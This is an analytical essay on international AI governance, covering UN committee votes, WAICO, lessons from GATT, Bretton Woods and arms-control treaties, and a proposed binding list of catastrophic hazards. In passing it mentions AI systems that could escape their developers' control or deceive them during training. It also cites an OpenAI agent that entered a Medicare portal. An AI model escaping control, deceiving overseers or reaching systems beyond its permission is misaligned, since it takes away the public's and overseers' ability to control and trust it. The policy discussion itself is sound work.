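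The UN's work on cyber security shows how long this can take. A group of government experts first met in 2004, and in 2015 it agreed on 11 norms of responsible behaviour for states. The General Assembly endorsed the norms, but they are still voluntary, and attacks on critical infrastructure continue. The article in The Indian Express argues from this that most AI rules can remain guidance if a few are mandatory from the start. It suggests independent testing above a computing threshold, deadlines for reporting serious incidents, advance notice of large training runs, and proof that a developer can suspend a dangerous system. These rules would limit governments' autonomy far less than a general AI treaty, but they would cover most advanced AI only if the United States accepted them.

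Governments have found it hard to agree even on the UN's role. Russia introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and addressed support for the panel and the Dialogue. In November 2026 the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The supporters made up 58% of those voting for or against, but only 41% of the UN's 193 members. The full Assembly votes separately on committee drafts, usually in December, and even if adopted there, the resolution would only be a recommendation.

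The vote is weak evidence of who wants binding rules, because much of the argument was about which forum should lead and who should write its texts. Canada and Norway voted against the draft, although both had supported the Finnish call for a possible new institution. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN negotiation before the real discussion had started. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

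Taken together, the instruments give governments and companies the following duties:

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it cover? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Six US companies | The companies, with outside auditors |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | No known legal duty | The two governments | Both governments together |
| WAICO agreement | Yes, after three ratifications | States that ratify it, mainly for contributions | The Council, by consensus or two-thirds |
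| Finnish-led call | No | Governments that endorse it, and developers it addresses | Each government and developer |
| Paris Call | No | Governments and companies that sign | Each signatory, under national standards |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, after five ratifications | States that ratify it, and the EU | Each member, with discussion among all of them |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No | All UN members may take part in the Dialogue | Experts in the panel, governments in the Dialogue |
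| Second Committee draft | No | All UN members | The General Assembly, by vote |
| Guterres's framework | Not settled | All UN members, if they agree | Governments, in talks yet to begin |

### Gatekeeping and a seat at the table

Many developing countries have a different worry from the United States and Europe, about who will control access to advanced AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow the technology seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would control access.

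Countries without advanced AI have reason to fear a limit set below what the leaders have already built. Suppose governments ban any new training run above a certain size, and only two countries have systems above it. Both keep their systems, but a country that hoped to build its own in five years never can, even though the same rule applies to everyone. The MIRI draft agreement would work this way, since its cap is lower than the computing power used to train some existing models.

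A limit well above today's best systems would instead stop the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. Supporters of a lower limit could offer countries that are behind access to existing systems, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civilian nuclear power. A country that accepted would still depend on the supplier to keep its promise.

Some governments prefer to accept no limits. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models to suit its own goals. President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate before harm occurs and to limit the liability of companies that work with AI agents. For these three governments, autonomy includes the freedom to take risks that richer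 countries would prefer they avoid. That freedom is easier to defend for a farming app than for a system that could help someone attack a power station in another country.

Other governments argue that a common body would give them more control than they have now. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI will affect every state and so needs rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, asked for an African role in making the rules and pointed to the continent's critical minerals. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

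The argument for a binding body is strongest for a country with no frontier developers. Barbados can pass any AI law it likes, but no leading company is based there, and its market is too small for companies to fear being excluded from it. It would give up very little by accepting common rules on testing, and it would gain some influence over companies that currently have no reason to listen to it.

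A small country's influence would depend on both its vote and the body's powers. WAICO gives small countries considerable voting power. SESEC lists 13 African members. If all 38 members voted, a decision would need 26 votes, so the 13 African governments could block it by voting together. But under its present functions, WAICO could not make OpenAI or DeepSeek test a model, so the African members could block only decisions that mattered little to either company. The two-member council in the MIRI draft could stop a training run anywhere in its members' territory, but no African country would have a vote on the council.

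Taking part also costs money. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund to build expertise in poorer countries. Zambia abstained on the November draft because nobody had secured the resources for developing countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Zambia has also signed the WAICO agreement, so its officials may soon have to attend two sets of meetings.

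## Which lessons from postwar institutions carry over to advanced AI, and which do not?

Supporters of common AI rules often point out that governments have managed global dangers before. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), for example, cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that many authors think it would be a mistake to copy any single institution, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also warns against this. The older institutions worked under particular conditions, so the value of each lesson depends on whether AI meets those conditions.

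### Start with a small club and widen it

The GATT began with 23 countries, and the WTO now has 166 members. Starting small worked because the founders gained from trading with each other even if nobody else joined, and outsiders then wanted the same access. When an outsider kept its tariffs high, the founders lost some sales, but the tariff cuts they had made among themselves remained in place.

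An AI club could start with the countries that have large markets or with those that have the computing power. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose starting with the large markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members would open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. These conditions would cover products sold in those markets, but not a model that a company uses only internally.

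A club would need different founders to cover most frontier development. Without the United States and China, it could cover only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the EU's share at about 5%. But the United States and China are the hardest pair to bring together.

Governments have already tried starting small with an AI institution. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France led, grew from 15 members in 2020 to 29 four years later, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Its authority did not grow with its membership. Backovsky and Bryson report in *Going Nuclear?* that the first Trump administration insisted on a clause keeping GPAI from developing high-level norms or policy. Bryson, who served as a GPAI expert, also recalls that members spent much of a meeting in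 Tokyo trying, without success, to persuade one member to admit an applicant. GPAI never had a stable budget, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

Countries usually had to offer tariff cuts to join the GATT. GPAI required much less of new members, so its growth is weak evidence about whether countries would join an institution with strict rules.

### Let a leading power underwrite the system

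Just after the Second World War, the United States produced almost half of the world's output. It could open its market, lend money and tolerate some cheating by its allies, and it wanted the postwar economic system to succeed. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, suggest that the Bretton Woods institutions may simply have been an expression of American power. If so, copying them without that power behind them would achieve little.

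America's share of world output has since fallen to slightly less than a quarter, but its share of AI computing is about three times that. It therefore has the means to underwrite an AI regime but lacks the will. In November 2026 President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A different president might not reverse this. Carnegie Endowment's *What Is Bretton Woods?* (2024) observes that Democrats and Republicans both now reject further trade liberalisation. But AI may be different. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

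Leading an AI regime would also require more sacrifice from the United States than leading the trade regime did. Opening the American market helped consumers at home and won access abroad for American exporters. An AI regime would mostly restrain American companies, and much of the benefit would go to foreigners. Backovsky and Bryson reply that the United States gained from leading on nuclear technology without controlling every decision. In 2003, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted the US government before the UN Security Council over weapons in Iraq. An agency can evidently depend on a powerful sponsor and still report honestly, but his report did not stop the invasion.

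### Leave safety valves for domestic policy

Bretton Woods members could adjust their exchange rates for particular reasons, as Greenspon notes, and GATT members could suspend a tariff cut in an emergency. These exceptions did limited harm. When the United States raised its duties on felt hats, Czechoslovak hat makers lost sales, but everyone else's tariff agreements kept their value, and the United States could lower the duties later.

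Leaving an AI safety rule could do far more damage. Suppose that each of ten countries has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe if it tests its systems, and a 1% chance if it does not. If all ten test, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year. If one stops, the chance rises to 1.9%, nearly doubling the danger for everybody. The other nine still prevent most of the risk, since the chance would be 9.6% if nobody tested.

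The result changes if the countries are unequal. Most of the protection could be lost if a country that does three-quarters of the world's frontier development left. The same could happen if a small country left and its developer published a dangerous model, because anyone could then copy it. Under trade rules, the EU could keep its ban on hormone-treated beef by accepting duties on its exports, but no payment could compensate for an engineered pandemic.

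Safety valves that let countries suspend shared rules still suit most AI policy. If a country suspended a shared rule on documenting recruitment software, foreign companies would have extra paperwork, and the country's government could offer them something in return.

### Enforce by withdrawing reciprocal benefits

If country A breaks a promise on tariffs, country B can raise one of its own tariffs by the same amount. Retaliation works because the violation is public and B can hurt A without doing itself much harm.

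Training runs are harder to monitor than tariffs. A government has to publish a tariff so that customs officers can collect it, but it can hide a training run and may not know about one that a company is hiding. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. In China, many of the best technical experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

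In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic and argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. Inspectors would have only a few leading companies to watch, which helps. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification technology, which suggests that some of it is not ready.

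Poor detection weakens any penalty. Suppose a developer saves 10 by skipping a test and loses sales worth 25 if anyone finds out. If detection is certain, cheating leaves it 15 worse off. If the chance of detection is 30%, its expected loss is only 7.5, so it gains 2.5 on average by cheating. The penalty deters it only if the chance of detection is above 40%.

Even with perfect detection, retaliation in kind would make no sense. If B stopped testing because A had stopped, both countries would be in more danger. B would have to withdraw something else, such as access to its market or chips, as under jurisdictional certification. That might persuade A to resume testing, but it would not undo the release of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

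### Advance in slow negotiating rounds

The first GATT round took eight months and the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91. Members lost some trade because of the delay, but tariffs worked much the same way at the end of the round as at the beginning. Repeated rounds also let governments see whether others kept small promises before making larger ones.

AI changes too fast for negotiating rounds like the GATT's. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At the slower rate, capabilities would slightly more than double during a round as short as the GATT's first, and grow about 8,000-fold during one as long as the Uruguay Round, which lasted 91 months. Nobody should expect the trend to continue that long, but even two years of it would leave negotiators with a text about obsolete systems.

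The arms control record is discouraging too. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 and still have no binding treaty. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes a recent setback in those talks.

Cihon and colleagues explain that agreements on new technologies are harder to reach when a few states have much more at stake than others, or when companies know more than governments. AI has both problems. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* warns that a few laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules.

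*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) nevertheless expects AI institutions to develop in steps, as nuclear ones have over some seventy years. That may well happen, but it does not make the intervening years safe. Governments could keep the useful part of the GATT's method by meeting at short, fixed intervals and building each time on rules already in force.

### Let independent judges settle disputes

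A trade court needs evidence that both sides can examine, a remedy that still helps after the ruling, and governments that would rather lose a case than disable the court. The WTO lost the third when the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. An AI court would also struggle to meet the first two conditions, because companies hold most of the evidence and a ruling might come years after the harm.

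One alternative is to have experts decide before anything goes wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which members would pause AI development once AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. This would be much faster than a lawsuit. But how much risk to accept is a political choice, and the institutes depend on government funding.

National testing centres have very unequal budgets. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American centre at $15 million and that of its British counterpart at almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Governments would probably find it easier to accept experts who only decided whether a model had passed an agreed test, while the treaty specified in advance what would happen if it failed.

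### One central body or several?

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues set out six considerations for choosing between one central AI body and several overlapping ones. Their predictions seem fairly accurate so far.

| Consideration | What they expected of a central body | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | More influence over states and other institutions | No AI body has gained the authority to show this |
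| Cost of taking part | Fewer meetings and less duplication, which helps poorer states | Zambia may soon have to staff both UN and WAICO meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | Slow to create and hard to repair | WAICO went from announcement to signature in a year, but with few duties |
| Breadth or depth | Strict rules for a few members, or weak rules for many | No body open to every state can enforce AI safety rules |
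| Forum shopping | Less freedom to choose a convenient forum, for better or worse | China created its own forum, and Kenya supports rival initiatives |
| Coordination | Fewer contradictory rules, but perhaps less experiment | GPAI joined the OECD, while UN members split over who should lead |

They also expected fragmentation to persist, and it has. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made the same forecast four years later.

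The evidence is strongest on the choice between breadth and depth. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded 15 AI instruments and institutions, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. None of the four open to every state scored above 3. The EU AI Act scored 5, and the Council of Europe convention scored 4.

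This scale measures an institution's formal structure, not how strict it is. GPAI also scored 4, although it could not set norms. Guey and colleagues scored WAICO 1 before its members signed their agreement. That agreement contains a charter, voting rules, contributions and a defined membership, so the score should now be at least 4. WAICO still cannot make anyone test a model, and it may be less open than they assumed, since its Council must approve new members.

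International bodies can also undermine each other unintentionally. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. This created a problem for climate policy because hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments later had to amend the protocol to reduce their use. A similar conflict could arise over AI if WAICO promoted open-source models for development while another body tried to keep the most dangerous ones from circulating. So far the UN has not treated WAICO as a rival. KBC quotes Guterres calling it a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative.

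In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil opposes a single agency because autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development need different expertise and divide governments in different ways. This is a good argument against one body for everything, but a weaker one against a central body with a narrow task. Cihon and colleagues think such a body could work if governments designed it well, but warn that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would block better efforts.

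### A short list with no opt-out

One design would set a binding minimum standard for a few catastrophic hazards and leave everything else to national law. Parts of this design appear in several existing proposals. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a treaty with a wide scope but specific duties only where states already agree. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) separates severe risks that need joint action from matters where national rules need only be compatible. As a developer, Microsoft would benefit from the second category.

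The list might contain three hazards:

- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- cyber attacks on essential services
- systems that escape their developer's control.

Governments should be able to agree fairly easily on the names of the risks. The White House accord already mentions biosecurity, chemical threats, cybersecurity and models that hack into systems in unintended ways, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. But the accord does not specify what an auditor must test, which governments would find much harder to agree on.

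Each member would have to make developers test for these hazards before they released a model or let it act on the internet. The internet condition matters because the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was never on sale. Members could set stricter rules, but they could not suspend the minimum without leaving the treaty.

Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating the test in every country. The body could keep a set of reference models whose dangerous abilities it already knew, and accept any national laboratory that identified at least 90% of the dangerous ones, whatever its method. A laboratory at that level would miss one dangerous model in ten. If a second laboratory in another country also had to approve each model, and the two made independent mistakes, only one dangerous model in 100 would get past both. The benefit would be smaller if both used similar tests,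 since they would tend to miss the same models.

Secrecy could prevent this. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that US testing had become a licence in practice, although nobody knew what a model had to do to pass and the eventual standard might not be public. If the standard were secret, other countries could not compare their own tests with it, but they could still ask how well the American laboratory did on the reference models.

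Members would review the tests every year and the list every three years. At a seven-month doubling time, capabilities would grow about threefold between annual reviews, but 35-fold in three years. The rules should stay in force if a review ends without agreement. Otherwise, one government could end them by refusing to renew. The numbers are better kept outside the treaty. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its thresholds guesses and notes that the nuclear treaty left inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

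### Sorting four policies

Testing for weapons-related capabilities belongs on the common list, because a model released in one country could help someone cause mass deaths in another. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this danger may be hypothetical, and that many other things also make weapons easier to build, such as more people having physics doctorates. This is a better argument against restricting models than against testing them, since testing is one way to find out whether the danger is real. If tests showed that several generations of models gave no useful help with building weapons, members could remove the hazard from the list.

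Copyright should stay mostly national. Japan broadly allows developers to train AI on copyrighted works, while the EU lets many copyright holders refuse. A wrong choice costs authors or developers money, but a later law or court ruling can partly repair the loss. The dispute arises because a company can train a model in a permissive country and then sell it in a strict one. Trade law already sets some minimum standards for copyright, so governments that want more could negotiate them there and do not need a rule that no country can opt out of.

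Fairness rules should also be national. A country can test recruitment software before its own employers use it, and countries disagree about which differences in treatment are unjust. Human rights advocates may object that freedom from discrimination is universal and that a government may be the one discriminating. This objection is serious because the same government would run the test, but human rights treaties and courts are better suited to the problem than a body that specialises in catastrophic hazards.

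**Limits on computing power** are the hardest case to judge from postwar experience. CNAS (2024) draws a parallel with nuclear governance, which slowed the spread of weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are also scarce and physical, but they have far more harmless uses than fissile material, and a cap would stop latecomers from building what the leaders already have.

Which lessons carry over depends on when a system becomes dangerous. If the danger begins with release, a test before release is enough, and each country can set its own limits on computing. If a model could escape or deceive its developers during training, that test would come too late, and a common limit on computing would be easier to justify. Governments that disagree about this might still agree to report large training runs to each other, which would restrict their autonomy much less than a ban.

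### Would the list stay short?

Governments have reason to doubt that an AI body would keep to its original purpose. The trade system began with tariffs and later added patents, and governments used a ship safety treaty to regulate ports. If an AI body had a rule that no government could refuse, campaigners and companies would want it to cover their own concerns. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that some developing countries already suspected that AI safety was a way to deny them access to the technology.

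In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball raises a related worry about national licensing. He thinks AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body, and that such a body would hold too much power and attract political pressure. A three-item list would address most of his concern about variety, but the body would still face political pressure.

Requiring ratification before each new hazard is added would help. So would limiting additions to harms that cross borders, that could kill very large numbers of people, and that no country could prevent alone, a test that would exclude copyright.

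The list could also come to cover more through reinterpretation, without any new entries. "Cyber attacks" might at first mean attacks on power stations and later cover any model that writes good code. Defining each hazard by a measured ability would make this harder, as would leaving interpretation to the members instead of a court. But a new danger might appear within months, and ratifying an addition could take years. Members could allow a large majority to make an emergency addition, which would lapse after 18 months for any country that had not ratified it. The list could then grow a little without every member's consent, and some governments would refuse to join because of that.

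### Would states accept a rule without an exit?

Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though it forbids reservations to its articles, so a member cannot stay in the convention while rejecting the ban on nerve gas. A member can leave the whole treaty on 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. An AI treaty could allow the same kind of exit, but with a longer notice period and the loss of mutual recognition for any country that left.

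The right to leave a treaty makes it easier to accept but less reliable. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The chemical weapons ban may also have been easier to accept because the great powers had other weapons. AI may have no substitute, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for limiting a technology without one.

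*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* gives a reason why AI could be the first. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its rivals, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its owner too. A government that believed this would need little persuading to stay in the treaty, but one that expected to control the system would still see an advantage in building it. The argument also does not apply to a model that is only very good at attacking other countries' networks.

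The United States and China have accepted some narrow limits. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two years later that their leaders also wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the 2026 talks included the second agreement. Both governments give up little by making such promises, because neither has to let anyone check whether it keeps them.

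For now, the objection is largely right about the United States. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Wiblin gives Democrats 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, so even if all of them supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes and a president willing to ratify it. In the meantime, other countries could adopt the minimum standard and require it of companies that sell to them. American developers would then have a reason to follow the standard abroad, but no treaty obligation would cover what they did at home.
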